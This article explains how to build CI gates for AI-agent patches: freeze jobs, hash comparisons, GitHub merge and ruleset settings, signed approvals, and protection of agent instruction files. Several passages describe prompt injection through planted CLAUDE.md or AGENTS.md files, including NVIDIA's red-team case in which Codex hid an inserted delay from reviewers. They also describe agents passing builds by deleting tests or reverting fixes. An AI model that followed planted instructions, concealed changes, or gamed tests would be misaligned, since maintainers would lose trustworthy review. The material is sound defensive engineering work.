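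A hash of the applied content covers the changes these tricks hide from the reviewer, while a hash of the review page's text would omit them. But hashing the applied content doesn't show those changes to the reviewer. A trusted job can help by listing every changed path with its old and new mode. `git diff-tree -r` produces this list if the job also tells it not to ignore submodules. In the list, mode 120000 is a symbolic link and 160000 is a submodule. The job can separately flag binary files and invisible characters.

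### SHA-1 and SHA-256 in Git

Most repositories still use SHA-1 for tree and commit hashes. A SHA-1 hash has 160 bits, so finding a collision should take about 2⁸⁰ attempts. Git's *Upcoming breaking changes* lists SHAttered, a 2017 attack that produced two valid PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2⁶³ operations, about 130,000 times fewer than expected. In 2020, an attack called Shambles took the same number of operations and let the attacker choose a different beginning for each file. Chacon estimates that a deliberate collision now costs a few tens of thousands of dollars.

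Since version 2.13, Git has by default used a hardened form of SHA-1 that isn't vulnerable to SHAttered. Git's developers still consider SHA-1 weak and expect researchers to find more attacks, which the existing protections might not stop. They plan to make SHA-256 the default for new repositories in Git 3.0.

Git has supported SHA-256 repositories since 2020, according to LWN, a news site covering Linux and free software, but hosting services have taken longer to do so. GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026) reports that GitLab has supported them for a year and that GitHub has announced a private beta. It gives spring 2027 as the planned date for Git 3.0. The schedule appears to be holding, since Nesbitt (2026) reported in *This Week in Source Control* on 2 December that the first preview of version 2.98, due that month, was out.

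The new default affects only newly created repositories, and a clone keeps the hash function of the original (carlson, 2025, *When should we release Git 3.0?*). Git's developers have no plan to deprecate SHA-1 repositories, so many gates will have to work with SHA-1 trees for years.

On the blog of GitButler, which makes Git software, Chacon argues that changing Git's default hash function will cause a great deal of trouble and bring almost no practical benefit. He notes that nobody has demonstrated a practical way to exploit a SHA-1 collision in Git. A gate can hash the stored patch with SHA-256 whichever function the repository uses, so it doesn't depend on whether he is right.

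This extra hash is most useful for changes that contain binary files. The known collision attacks leave blocks of meaningless data in both files, which would look odd in Python code but not in an image or a PDF, whose bytes a reviewer can't read. If the patch includes the binary content, the patch's SHA-256 covers that content directly. The base commit would still be identified by a SHA-1 hash, but to exploit this, an attacker would first have to get one file of a colliding pair merged in an earlier change.

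## Tying tests, approval and merge to one change

A maintainer approves the leap-year fix at noon, and a job merges it five minutes later. If somebody replaces the change in between, unapproved code enters the main branch under the approval given to the earlier version. This is a check-to-use gap, in which the pipeline checks one version of a change and then uses another. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) guidance *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker can use the gap to add dangerous code just before the merge.

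Agents make a swap harder to notice because they often keep changing a pull request after somebody has looked at it. *We Gave an Agent Production Code Access and Then Tried to Sleep at Night* (Johner, 2026) describes PatchPilot, an in-house tool for fixing known vulnerabilities across thousands of repositories. The agent only edits files. An ordinary program inspects the result, commits it, opens a pull request and waits for CI. If CI fails, the program has the agent repair the code and then pushes the new version, up to a fixed number of attempts. A reviewer who approved the first version would not have seen any later versions.

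### The gate, step by step

The protocol below closes the gap for a project whose privileged job itself puts the change on the main branch. It adds a job called `freeze` between `propose` and `test` in the date library's workflow.

1. `propose` uploads the agent's patch as an artifact, as before.
2. `freeze` downloads the patch by its artifact ID on a new machine. It records the patch's SHA-256, the base commit, and the tree that results from applying the patch to that commit. It runs no code from the repository or the patch.
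3. `test` and the reviewer each work on a copy of the frozen patch, applied to the recorded base commit.
4. The reviewer approves. The approval record names the reviewer and contains the three values from `freeze`.
5. The privileged job downloads the patch on another new machine, recomputes its SHA-256 and compares the result with the approved value.
6. The job confirms that the main branch still points to the approved base commit, applies the patch, and compares the resulting tree with the approved one.
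7. The job commits that tree and pushes it.

`freeze` needs only a few commands:

```sh
base=$(git rev-parse HEAD)
hash=$(sha256sum < "$RUNNER_TEMP/change.patch" | cut -d' ' -f1)
git apply --cached "$RUNNER_TEMP/change.patch"
tree=$(git write-tree)
```

The `--cached` option applies the patch only to Git's index, which lists the files for the next commit, so the agent's files never reach the working folder, where another program might load them. The `freeze` job passes on the three values as job outputs, which other jobs can read but not change.

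The privileged job receives the approved values as `HASH`, `BASE` and `TREE`:

```sh
set -e                                   # stop at the first failure
patch="$RUNNER_TEMP/change.patch"
test "$(sha256sum < "$patch" | cut -d' ' -f1)" = "$HASH"
test "$(git ls-remote origin refs/heads/main | cut -f1)" = "$BASE"
git read-tree "$BASE"
git apply --cached "$patch"
tree=$(git write-tree)
test "$tree" = "$TREE"
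commit=$(git -c user.name=bot -c user.email=bot@example.org \
  commit-tree "$tree" -p "$BASE" -m "Approved change")
git push origin "$commit:refs/heads/main"
```

The fourth line gets the main branch's current commit from the server. The local copy may be out of date, because GitHub's checkout step normally fetches the commit that the run started from, even if the branch has since moved. Someone could still merge another change between this check and the push, but unless the push is forced, the server rejects it if the new commit doesn't descend from the branch's current one.

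A project can collect the approval by putting the privileged job in an environment that requires a reviewer. GitHub attaches the approval to that run, so it covers the values that `freeze` recorded there. But the reviewer must read the frozen patch rather than whatever is on the agent's branch at the time.

As a formula, the privileged job accepts the change only if

*H*(*P*) = *h* ∧ *M* = *b* ∧ *T*(*b*, *P*) = *t* ∧ *C*(*h*, *b*, *t*) ∧ *A*(*h*, *b*, *t*)

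where ∧ means "and".

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *P* | the patch file that the privileged job is about to apply |
| *H*(*P*) | the SHA-256 of that file |
| *M* | the commit the main branch points to when the job acts |
| *T*(*b*, *P*) | the hash of the tree that results from applying *P* to commit *b* |
| *h*, *b*, *t* | the patch hash, base commit and tree hash that `freeze` recorded |
| *C*(*h*, *b*, *t*) | true if the required tests passed on exactly that change |
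| *A*(*h*, *b*, *t*) | true if someone with the authority to approve exactly that change has done so and not withdrawn it |

The same patch on the same base commit should always give the same tree, but comparing the trees catches differences between machines, such as a Git setting that strips trailing spaces, and faults in the software that applies the patch. *C* and *A* take the same three values because a genuine test result for one tree and a genuine approval of another could still leave the merged code unchecked.

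### What the gate depends on

The reference values have to come from `freeze`, because an attacker who supplied both the patch and its hash could change them together. `freeze` only fixes which patch will be tested and reviewed; it can't detect whether that patch is malicious. It has to run before the tests start, because otherwise the agent's code could swap the patch during the tests, and `freeze` would record a patch that nobody had tested.

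The privileged job must not reuse the workspace or machine where the tests ran, because test code could have replaced `git` or `sha256sum` with a program that prints the expected values.

Even when all the values match, the test result may be weak evidence, because the change can edit the tests. An agent could remove the leap-year failure by deleting the test that exposes it, and the gate would accept the change because the tests passed on that same change. Johner found that PatchPilot's models tended to get the build passing again by reverting their own earlier edits, which can undo the fix in a security patch. The team now instructs the agent to keep the fix and repair whatever it broke.

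A project can get better evidence by also running the base commit's tests against the new code. This reveals deleted or weakened tests, although a legitimate change in behaviour will also fail some old tests. It doesn't stop malicious code from interfering with the tests while they run. For PatchPilot, the controlling program could scan the finished software for the original vulnerability, because a build with the fix reverted would fail that scan.

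The recorded test result also needs protection. On GitHub, a required status check is a named test result that must be positive before a change can be merged. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, any person or program with write access to the repository can set the state of any such check. Maintainers can require a check to come from a particular GitHub App, but all of a project's GitHub Actions workflows report through the same app, so a job with the same name in another workflow may still satisfy the rule.

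Someone could also weaken the gate's own settings between the check and the use. Under GitHub's safe-outputs specification, the compiler hashes a workflow's configuration when it produces the workflow, and GitHub checks the hash at run time. This would reveal, for example, that someone had removed the limit on how many operations an agent may request.

### One honest run and three failures

Suppose `freeze` records patch a7f0, base commit 51c2 and tree e934 (real hashes are much longer). The next table shows what the privileged job finds in four runs.

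| Run | Patch | Main branch | Tree | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run | a7f0 | 51c2 | e934 | pushes the change |
| Patch swapped after testing | 0b6d | not checked | not computed | stops |
| Commit pushed after approval | a7f0 | 51c2 | e934 | pushes only the approved patch |
| Main branch moved | a7f0 | 77ae | not computed | stops |

In the honest run, the tests pass and the reviewer reads and approves the frozen patch. The privileged job gets the same three values and pushes the change.

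During the tests in the second run, the agent's code replaces the stored artifact with a patch containing the wrongly indented version of `is_valid`. If the privileged job downloads the artifact by name, it computes 0b6d and stops before Git reads the patch. If it requests the original artifact ID, it finds no artifact and also stops.

In the third run, the agent opens a pull request for people to read. A reviewer approves it at head commit c81d, and the agent then pushes 94be. The privileged job ignores the branch and applies the frozen patch, so 94be is not included. A job that merged the pull request by number would include 94be. To prevent this, it must pass c81d to GitHub as the expected head commit, and GitHub will then reject the merge.

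In the last run, the main branch is at 77ae because a maintainer merged another pull request while the reviewer was reading. Such a merge is not an attack, and on a busy project it will be by far the most common reason for the gate to stop.

### When the main branch has moved

Suppose the agent's fix relies on the library's `parse` function raising an error for an impossible date such as 30 February. The pull request that somebody else merged makes `parse` return an empty value instead. The two changes are in different files and each passes the tests alone, but together they make the library accept impossible dates.

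If the gate rejects the change, the agent has to start again from the new base commit. This prevents anyone from merging an unchecked combination, but the project pays for another agent run, and the reviewer has to read a patch that may differ from the last one. A slow change to a busy project might never be merged, because the main branch could move again during every attempt.

To re-test, a trusted job applies the same patch to 77ae, records the new base commit and tree, and runs the tests again. In the example, a test for impossible dates would fail and reveal the problem. The old approval covered a different base, so strictly the reviewer should approve again. Asking for a new approval only when the other change touched the same files would save time, but it would miss the `parse` problem.

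Merging automatically takes the least work, and Git will do it whenever two changes don't overlap. The main branch then holds a combination that nobody has tested or reviewed. An attacker could exploit this by splitting a harmful change into two parts that each look harmless and waiting for the pipeline to combine them.

Re-testing is probably the best default for ordinary code, with a new approval if the project can manage one. Automatic merging is much less risky when the checks come after the merge, as in GitHub Agentic Workflows, where the reviewer sees the combined version. Maintainers still have to arrange for CI to run on that version, because GitHub doesn't start CI by default.

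### How applying a patch can change the hashes

GitHub Agentic Workflows applies the agent's patch with `git am --3way`, which turns a patch in email format into a commit. The new commit keeps the author and message but has a new commit date, and its parent is whichever commit is checked out. Its hash will therefore differ from that of the agent's commit even if every file is identical.

The `--3way` option can also change the files. If the patch doesn't fit the current files, Git uses the shortened hashes in the patch to find the versions the agent edited, applies the patch to those versions, and merges the result with the current files. The final tree contains other people's changes as well as the agent's, so it won't match the tree the agent tested. A merge without conflicts shows only that the edits didn't overlap.

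Replaying commits so that GitHub can sign them also changes their hashes. The signing interface can't represent merge commits, which an agent creates if it merges the main branch into its own. A maintainer who needs to keep merge commits can switch to an ordinary push, but GitHub won't sign the commits. With either method, the gate should compare the tree after the last step that rewrites anything, then record the new commit hash for later checks.

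### GitHub's merge settings

Many projects will prefer to merge through a pull request, because a protected main branch rejects direct pushes unless the maintainers grant an exception. GitHub can do part of each comparison for these projects, but most of the settings that do this are optional.

| Question at the merge | GitHub feature | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the head commit the approved one? | expected head commit | changes to the main branch |
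| Has the approved difference changed? | dismissal of stale approvals | whether anyone has tested the result |
| Has someone else approved the latest push? | approval of the most recent push | older approvals still count |
| Did the tests run on the current main branch? | strict status checks or a merge queue | whether the tests are any good |

A program that merges a pull request can send GitHub the expected head commit. If the actual head is different, GitHub refuses the merge with a conflict error, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull requests*. The program should take the expected commit from the approval record. If it instead asks GitHub for the current head just before merging and sends that back, it will merge whatever an attacker has pushed since the review.

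GitHub can also merge in the background. If the program doesn't specify a commit, GitHub uses the head at the time of the request and cancels the merge if somebody pushes before the merge runs. This catches only pushes made after the request, so a commit pushed between the approval and the request would still be merged. A customer asked GitLab for the same safeguard, and GitLab's *SHA parameter in accept merge request API* explains that it helps prevent race conditions and unintended merges.

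GitHub's setting for dismissing stale approvals is closer to the gate's hash comparison. GitHub records the diff that the reviewer approved and dismisses the approval if that diff changes. A new commit can change the diff, and so can merging a related pull request into the target branch. GitHub also dismisses approvals when the merge base, the last commit that the two branches share, brings in new changes. If someone builds the merge by hand and pushes it to the protected branch, GitHub rejects the push unless the contents exactly match the merge that GitHub generated.

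Projects that find it too slow to collect every approval again can instead require that someone other than the last person to push has approved the latest version. Under this rule, if a project requires three approvals, two of them may be for an earlier version. GitHub describes the rule as a compromise, and recommends dismissing stale reviews if the project is worried about attackers adding code to approved pull requests.

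This setting is also weaker when an agent pushes the code, because it compares accounts. A developer can tell an agent what to write and then approve the result from their own account, so one person both commissions and approves the change. GitHub forbids this for Copilot, but a company's own bot may have no such rule. Agents shouldn't supply the approvals either. In its instructions for agentic workflows, GitHub recommends limiting an agent's reviews to comments by default.

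An attacker might try to remove an objection instead of adding an approval. By default, anyone who can write to the repository can dismiss a review that requests changes. A setting GitHub announced in July (*Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*, 2026) lets maintainers name the people, teams and apps that may do this. An agent with a write token shouldn't be among them. GitHub also blocks a merge while another open pull request for the same commit has a rejected review, so opening a second pull request from that commit doesn't get around an objection.

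### Merge queues

Strict status checks make authors update their branches with the latest main branch before merging, so the tests run on the combined code. But every merge puts all the other pull requests out of date. If ten are waiting and everybody updates after each merge, the project may need 55 test runs (10 + 9 + … + 1). An update can also dismiss the approvals.

A merge queue automates the updates. According to GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, GitHub creates a temporary branch containing the latest main branch, the new pull request and any pull requests ahead of it. If the tests pass on that branch, GitHub merges the pull request. If they fail, GitHub removes the pull request from the queue and rebuilds the temporary branches for those behind it. If nothing fails, ten pull requests need 20 test runs, one each before they join the queue and one each inside it.

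The merge queue's temporary branch has a different commit hash from the pull request, so a gate that looks for the approved head commit there won't find it. The gate has to check the head commit when the pull request joins the queue and the tree when the pull request leaves. Reviewers approve each change separately, so only the tests check the combined changes.

GitHub's merge queue can also let a pull request that fails its tests into the main branch. If maintainers leave "Only merge non-failing pull requests" off, only the last pull request in a group has to pass. GitHub offers this option to accommodate tests that fail at random. But the last pull request might pass because it deletes the test that an earlier one failed, so projects that accept code from agents should probably turn the setting on.

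A merge queue can also produce a wrong result when every approval is valid. On 23 April 2026, a fault in GitHub's merge queue caused some merges to undo changes merged earlier. GitHub (2026) reports that the fault affected 658 repositories and 2,092 pull requests, and that it occurred when the queue squashed a group of more than one pull request. GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026), the status report from that day, puts the faulty merges between 16:05 and 20:43 UTC.

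A project could have caught this by calculating the expected tree itself. Since 2022, GitHub has created merge commits with merge-ort, the default strategy in recent versions of Git. GitHub's *Merge commits now created using the merge-ort strategy* (2022) says this makes local results more consistent with its own. Comparing the main branch with the queue's temporary branch would be simpler, but it would miss the fault if the temporary branch already contained it.

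### Signed approval records

A hash identifies a change but doesn't show who approved it or under which rules. GitHub keeps that information in its own records. LWN reports that a speaker asked how anyone could confirm, six months or a year later, that a pull request had gone through all its checks. People outside the organization may not be able to see those records.

Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* that an attacker who takes over one administrator's account can switch off a rule, push a change and switch the rule back on. Developers also have no independent way to check that the hosting service applied the rules.

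Digital signatures can make these records verifiable elsewhere. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has altered the record. The following systems apply this to source code in different ways:

| Record | What the signature covers | Who checks it | What it adds to a bare hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| in-toto statement | a claim and the hash of whatever it concerns | whoever receives it | a signer and a specific claim |
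| SLSA source summary | the repository, the commit and the level it reached | people and programs that use the code | the rules that applied to the branch |
| gittuf approval | the branch, its previous state and the resulting tree | anyone who can fetch the repository | the approver's key and the exact transition |

in-toto is a common format for signed statements, called attestations. Each statement has a subject, identified by its hash, and a predicate containing the claim, such as that a certain person approved the change. The signature covers both, so nobody can move a genuine approval to another commit. in-toto doesn't determine whose signature a project should accept. The project has to decide that, and it must keep the signing key away from any job that runs the agent or its code.

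SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets requirements for how software is made. SLSA's *Source* describes its source track, which has four levels. Level 1 requires version control, and level 2 adds a reliable history with evidence of how each version was created. Level 3 requires the hosting service to enforce the organization's rules, and level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch.

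The level 4 rules are much like the gate. Reviewers must approve the final version, including anything added during the review, and an approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another. The rules allow well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a release branch.

An agent doesn't count as one of the two trusted people, so a change it wrote needs two human reviewers. SLSA lets an organization make an exception for a trusted robot, but only if no one acting alone can influence the robot's identity or code. An agent that follows instructions in a stranger's issue would be a poor candidate for this exception, even if its own code never changes.

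The hosting service, or another authority with enough evidence, issues a signed summary of the level each commit reached. A release job could check this summary before building the commit. The summary also helps when an administrator briefly switches off a rule, because SLSA requires the record of continuous enforcement to start again after any lapse. This works only if the issuer is honest and notices the lapse. The summary can't replace the gate before a merge, because it describes a version that already exists.

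SLSA has no standard format for the more detailed evidence, such as who reviewed what, so a checker may need separate code for each hosting service. The specification's list of values for the summary also stops at level 3, so a checker can't rely on that field to confirm that two people reviewed a change.

gittuf stores the rules, approvals and history in the Git repository itself. An approval in gittuf contains the branch, the state it is in before the change, and the tree that the merge should produce. These correspond to *b* and *t* in the formula. gittuf doesn't need the patch hash *h*, because the starting point and the resulting tree already determine the difference. If the main branch moves before the merge, the approval no longer fits and the reviewer has to sign a new one.

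When somebody updates a branch, gittuf adds a signed entry to a log. The entry contains the branch's new commit and the hash of the previous entry, so removing or reordering entries breaks the chain. The log helps even when commits are signed because, as *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) explains, Git doesn't sign the pointer from a branch to its latest commit. A hostile server could move the branch back to an older commit, perhaps from before a security fix, and that commit's signature would still be valid.

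To verify a change, gittuf finds the rules that were in force at the time and checks whether an authorised key signed the log entry. If the rules require more than one signature, it looks for approvals of the same change. It ignores an approval from the key that signed the entry, so nobody can push a change and also count as its second approver. Yelgundhalli and colleagues measured the overhead on large repositories, including those of Git and Kubernetes. The extra data increased storage by less than 4%, and verifying a push took less than 0.59 seconds.

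On an ordinary hosting service, gittuf detects a forbidden push only after it happens, when somebody's copy fails verification. To use gittuf as a gate, a project has to run the verification in its privileged job before releasing anything. Reviewers can keep working on GitHub, because gittuf includes a command that records a GitHub approval as an attestation. That attestation probably depends on GitHub's record of who approved, so the project loses some of the independence gittuf was meant to provide.

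gittuf has also had a check-to-use problem of its own. PT Security's *PT-2026-38414* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker with permission to push to the log restore an old set of rules. gittuf checked that the current owners' keys had signed the rules, but not that the rules were the latest ones. Version 0.14.0 fixed the flaw.

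## Blocking changes to files that control the pipeline

A project keeps many of its rules in the same repository as its code, so one patch can change both. Suppose the agent fixes the leap-year crash and, in the same patch, edits the workflow file so that the `test` job no longer runs the tests. A reviewer who concentrates on the date code approves the patch. The gate then applies the edited workflow, and every later change enters the main branch untested.

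A mistake in a trust-control file weakens the checks that later changes must pass, while a mistake in `dates.py` gives wrong dates but leaves those checks unchanged. Some edits to trust-control files even weaken the checks on the change that contains them, because a runner or an agent reads the new version before anyone has accepted it.

### Six kinds of trust-control file

| Kind | Examples | When an edit takes effect |
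|---|---|---|
| Workflow definitions and local actions | `.github/workflows/`, `action.yml` | on the change's own run under `pull_request`, otherwise usually after the merge |
| Ownership and review rules | `CODEOWNERS` | after the merge |
| Agent instructions and tools | `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md`, `.claude/` | when an agent starts in a folder that contains them |
| Dependency manifests and lockfiles | `pyproject.toml`, `package.json`, `uv.lock` | when a job or a developer installs the packages |
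| Git hooks and attributes | `.husky/`, `.githooks/`, `.gitattributes` | when somebody commits or views a diff |
| Build and test configuration | `Makefile`, `conftest.py` | when a job builds or tests the change |

`CODEOWNERS` assigns people or teams to paths, and GitHub can require their approval for changes there. A manifest names the packages a project needs. A Git hook is a script that Git runs at a set moment, such as just before a commit. Git doesn't run hooks from a project's ordinary files unless configured to, but tools such as Husky set this up during installation. The Python test tool pytest loads `conftest.py` before it runs the tests.

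A file's name doesn't always show what the file controls. The date library's `propose` job starts `ci/run-agent.sh`, which looks like any other script but controls how the agent runs. Isbarov and colleagues cite a survey that lists `.rubocop.yml`, the settings file of a Ruby style checker, among the places where an attacker can plant instructions for an agent.

If `CLAUDE.md` is a symbolic link to `docs/guide.md`, or tells the agent to read that guide, then editing the guide changes the agent's instructions without changing `CLAUDE.md`. Maintainers have to follow such links and references when they decide which files to protect.

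### The path check

The gate can look for these files by comparing the base commit with the tree that `freeze` recorded:

1. List every path that differs, with its old and new file modes. Switch off rename detection, so that both paths of a renamed file appear.
2. Convert each path to a standard form, in lower case and without dots or spaces at the end of a file or folder name.
3. Hold the change if any path, including a deleted one, matches a protected name or folder.
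4. Hold it if a path was or will become a symbolic link or a submodule, or if it contains characters that two operating systems might interpret differently.
5. Reject a held change, or send it to a maintainer with the authority to approve that kind of file.

For the date library, a short version could look like this:

```python
import subprocess, sys

NAMES = {"codeowners", "agents.md", "claude.md", "gemini.md",
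         "action.yml", "action.yaml", "makefile", "gnumakefile",
         "conftest.py", "pytest.ini", "tox.ini", "setup.cfg",
         "setup.py", "pyproject.toml", "uv.lock"}
FOLDERS = {"ci"}                          # scripts that workflows run

base, tree = sys.argv[1:]
out = subprocess.run(
    ["git", "diff-tree", "-r", "-z", "--no-renames",
     "--ignore-submodules=none", base, tree],
    check=True, capture_output=True).stdout.decode()
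fields = out.split("\0")[:-1]

held = []
for info, path in zip(fields[::2], fields[1::2]):
    modes = set(info[1:].split()[:2])
    parts = [p.rstrip(" .").lower() for p in path.split("/")]
    if (modes & {"120000", "160000"}      # symbolic link or submodule
            or not (path.isascii() and path.isprintable())
            or "\\" in path
            or any(p.startswith(".") for p in parts)
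            or parts[0] in FOLDERS
            or parts[-1] in NAMES):
        held.append(path)
if held:
    sys.exit("A maintainer must approve: " + ascii(held))
```

The old paths matter because moving `.github/workflows/test.yml` to `docs/test.txt` switches off the tests, and the new path alone looks harmless. Letter case matters because Windows and macOS usually ignore it, so a program that tries to open `CLAUDE.md` there will also open a file named `claude.md`. The list includes `GNUmakefile` because GNU Make uses it instead of `Makefile` if both exist. A project with Japanese file names would need a more careful rule, because holding every non-ASCII path would be a nuisance.

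The privileged job runs the check after it has compared the trees and before it commits:

```sh
git show "$BASE:ci/check_paths.py" > "$RUNNER_TEMP/check_paths.py"
python3 -I "$RUNNER_TEMP/check_paths.py" "$BASE" "$tree"
```

The first line takes the checker and its list from the base commit. If a patch edits `check_paths.py` to remove `CODEOWNERS` from the list, the old version still checks the patch and holds it, because `ci` is also a protected folder. If `ci` weren't on the list, the project could merge the edit, and the weaker checker would then run on the next change. The `-I` option stops Python from loading modules from the working folder.

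If an agent pushes to its own branch of the original repository, this check needs to run before each push. GitHub may run an edited workflow as soon as it is pushed, so a check at merge time would be too late. A merge-time check could also miss an edit that a later commit reversed.

### Protected files in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs a similar check when an agent asks to open a pull request or push to an existing one. GitHub protects these files by default:

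- package manifests and lockfiles for a dozen or so package tools, wherever they are in the repository
- instruction files and folders for agents, such as `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `.claude/`
- `CODEOWNERS`, and `DESIGN.md`, which gives coding agents guidance on design
- `README.md`, `CONTRIBUTING.md`, `CHANGELOG.md`, `SECURITY.md` and `CODE_OF_CONDUCT.md`, because agents often load them as context
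- every top-level folder whose name begins with a dot, which includes `.github/`, `.husky/` and `.vscode/`

The documentation's detailed table lists some instruction files only for certain agents, with `CLAUDE.md` for Claude and `AGENTS.md` for Codex and Copilot, while its general list names all of these files. A project that uses one company's agent to write code and another's to review it should confirm that its workflow protects both agents' files.

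The maintainer chooses what happens when a change touches a protected file:

| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| `blocked` | the operation fails with an error |
| `fallback-to-issue` | the job opens an issue, where a person can review the change and apply or reject it |
| `request_review` | the job opens the pull request with a warning and tries to add a review that requests changes |
| `allowed` | the job accepts the change as usual |

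The default `protected-files` policy for new pull requests is probably `request_review`, although GitHub's documentation still gave `blocked` on 25 May 2026 and didn't mention `request_review`. Three days earlier, a maintainer had merged GitHub's *Add request_review protected-files mode for create_pull_request* (2026), which introduced `request_review` and made it the default. The merged code is better evidence than a page that omits the option. The change didn't cover pushes to existing pull requests, for which the documented default is `blocked`. A later release could change either default, so a project that relies on blocking should write `protected-files: blocked` in its workflow.

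The new default is much weaker. If GitHub's interface rejects the review, the job records a warning and leaves the pull request open. GitHub doesn't let an account request changes on its own pull request, so in that case the job posts an ordinary comment, which doesn't prevent a merge. This may happen often, because the same job opens and reviews the pull request. While the pull request is open, a reviewing agent can also read a new `CLAUDE.md` before any person has read the warning.

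The check must also examine the same data that the job will apply. By default, the product now carries the agent's commits in a Git bundle, a file of Git objects, although maintainers can still choose the `git am` method. In bundle mode, GitHub generates a separate patch for the file checks to read. If an attacker who controlled the agent's job could supply a harmless patch with a different bundle, the check would pass and the privileged job would apply changes that the check had not examined. The privileged job can prevent this by taking the list of changed paths from the bundle itself.

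GitHub has stricter rules for the experimental operation that lets an agent merge a pull request. It blocks the merge if the change touches a protected file or if the target is the default branch (GitHub, 2026).

### The workflow configuration hash

The configuration hash in GitHub Agentic Workflows covers the frontmatter, which is the header of the maintainer's Markdown file. If someone has changed a setting there since the last compilation, the run stops.

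Anyone who can change both the Markdown file and the compiled YAML file can defeat the header hash check by recompiling. GitHub accepts that risk and recommends branch protection, code review and signed commits to reduce it. The check also misses edits to the compiled YAML that leave the header unchanged. A trusted job can catch these edits by recompiling the Markdown with the same compiler version and comparing the whole YAML file with the stored one.

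By default, the hash doesn't cover the body of the Markdown file, which describes the agent's task. GitHub loads the body when the workflow runs, so maintainers can reword the task without recompiling. An attacker who got a new body merged could give the agent a different task without causing a mismatch. GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference* describes a setting, `inlined-imports`, that copies the body into the compiled file and includes it in the hash. The setting seems worth the extra recompiling for an agent that can open pull requests.

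### Who can bypass GitHub's own controls

Projects that don't use GitHub's agent product can still protect files through its general controls.

| Control | Where the rule is | What it covers | Who can bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-owner review | the `CODEOWNERS` file | the paths it lists | administrators and others with bypass rights |
| Ruleset that requires a team | GitHub's settings | paths that match a pattern | people and apps on the bypass list, and anyone who can edit the ruleset |
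| Permission to edit workflows | the token | files in `.github/workflows/` | any holder of a token with that permission |

GitHub reads `CODEOWNERS` from the branch that will receive the change, so a pull request can't remove its own reviewer, but once merged it can remove the reviewer of later pull requests. GitHub looks for the file in `.github/`, then in the root folder, then in `docs/`, and uses the first it finds. A new file in `.github/` can therefore override an existing one in the root folder, so the path check looks for the filename in every folder. Maintainers also have to make code-owner approval mandatory, because with the file alone GitHub only requests a review from the owners.

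A ruleset is a group of branch rules that administrators keep in GitHub's settings, so a patch cannot change them. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) describes a rule that requires a set number of approvals from a named team for changes to certain files. Its example requires two approvals for workflow and YAML files. An organization can apply the rule to all its repositories at once, so this is probably the best general protection for files that control the pipeline.

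Administrators can usually get past both kinds of review. GitHub used to let people with bypass rights edit a protected branch on its website without warning them that they were breaking a rule. It now displays a warning and suggests creating a new branch, but they can still commit directly. An agent's account should have no bypass rights, because a warning won't deter the agent.

Palo Alto Networks' *Required reviews can be bypassed using GitHub Actions* explains that someone with write access can also create a workflow that approves and merges their own pull request. GitHub has a setting that can block these approvals, but it also controls whether workflows may open pull requests, which the date library's `publish` job has to do. If the maintainers let workflows do both, they should require approval from a named team for trust-control files, because the workflow's bot account isn't on that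 team.

A token without permission to edit workflow files can't push changes to them. GitHub never gives this permission to the repository token, so `publish` can't push a patch that changes a workflow, even if the reviewer approves it. A GitHub App or a personal token can have the permission, so projects that use either to start CI on the agent's pull requests should leave it out. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a maintainer must configure an App and set `allow-workflows` before the privileged job can edit workflow files. The compiler doesn't allow the token used by the agent's GitHub reading tools to have that write permission. Withholding the permission doesn't protect local actions or scripts outside the workflow folder, so the path check is still necessary.

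The central rules in GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* also limit what an edited workflow can do. If a patch adds a forbidden trigger to a workflow file, GitHub won't start a run from that trigger. Some central settings are easier to reverse, such as the organization variable that stops agentic workflows from opening pull requests, which a repository can override with its own variable.

### Loading agent instructions from the base commit

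Blocking an edit to `CLAUDE.md` from being merged doesn't protect an agent that reviews the pull request before the merge. That agent should get its instructions from the base commit and see the proposed edit only in the diff. An untrusted contributor's text can still reach the model, but models are much less likely to follow instructions in a diff they are reviewing than in an instruction file.

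The simplest method is to start the agent in a checkout of the base commit and give it the change as a patch. If the agent needs the changed files in place, the workflow has to delete every instruction file from the proposed version, at every level of the folder tree, and then copy in those from the base commit. Copying without deleting would leave in place any instruction file a stranger had added, such as a `CLAUDE.md` in a project that had none.

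When a pull request starts a workflow, GitHub Agentic Workflows runs a step called "Restore agent config folders". GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) reports that this step used to run after the maintainers' preparation steps, so it overwrote any skills (reusable instructions for the agent) that those steps had installed. GitHub corrected the order in April, and files that the preparation steps write now survive. This keeps the maintainers' own skills in place, but a preparation step that installs packages chosen by the pull request could also leave instructions behind.

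The actions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google loaded the unmerged file in GitInject's tests, but current versions may behave differently. A maintainer can test a particular version by opening a pull request from a fork with an instruction file containing a request to include a harmless word in the review. If the word appears, the agent loaded the file. If it doesn't, the agent may still have loaded the file and ignored the instruction, so the maintainer also needs to check the logs or the action's code.

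### An instruction file written during the build

Clean instructions at the start of a job don't protect an agent if other code can replace them while it works. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrates this with OpenAI's Codex. NVIDIA's red team wrote a small Go program that depended on a malicious library. A developer then asked Codex to change the program's greeting.

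The build ran the library, which detected Codex's environment from a variable and wrote an `AGENTS.md` file into the project. The library would have done nothing on an ordinary developer's machine. Codex followed the file and added a five-minute delay to the program. The file also included instructions to leave the delay out of the pull request description, and Codex added a code comment meant to stop other models from mentioning it. Codex had no internet access during the test, so a firewall wouldn't have prevented any of this.

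Git had never tracked `AGENTS.md`, so a patch made only from tracked files would leave it out. The path check would find only an edit to an ordinary Go file and let it through. The patch would still contain the delay, which a reviewer could find by reading the code but might miss by relying on the agent's summary.

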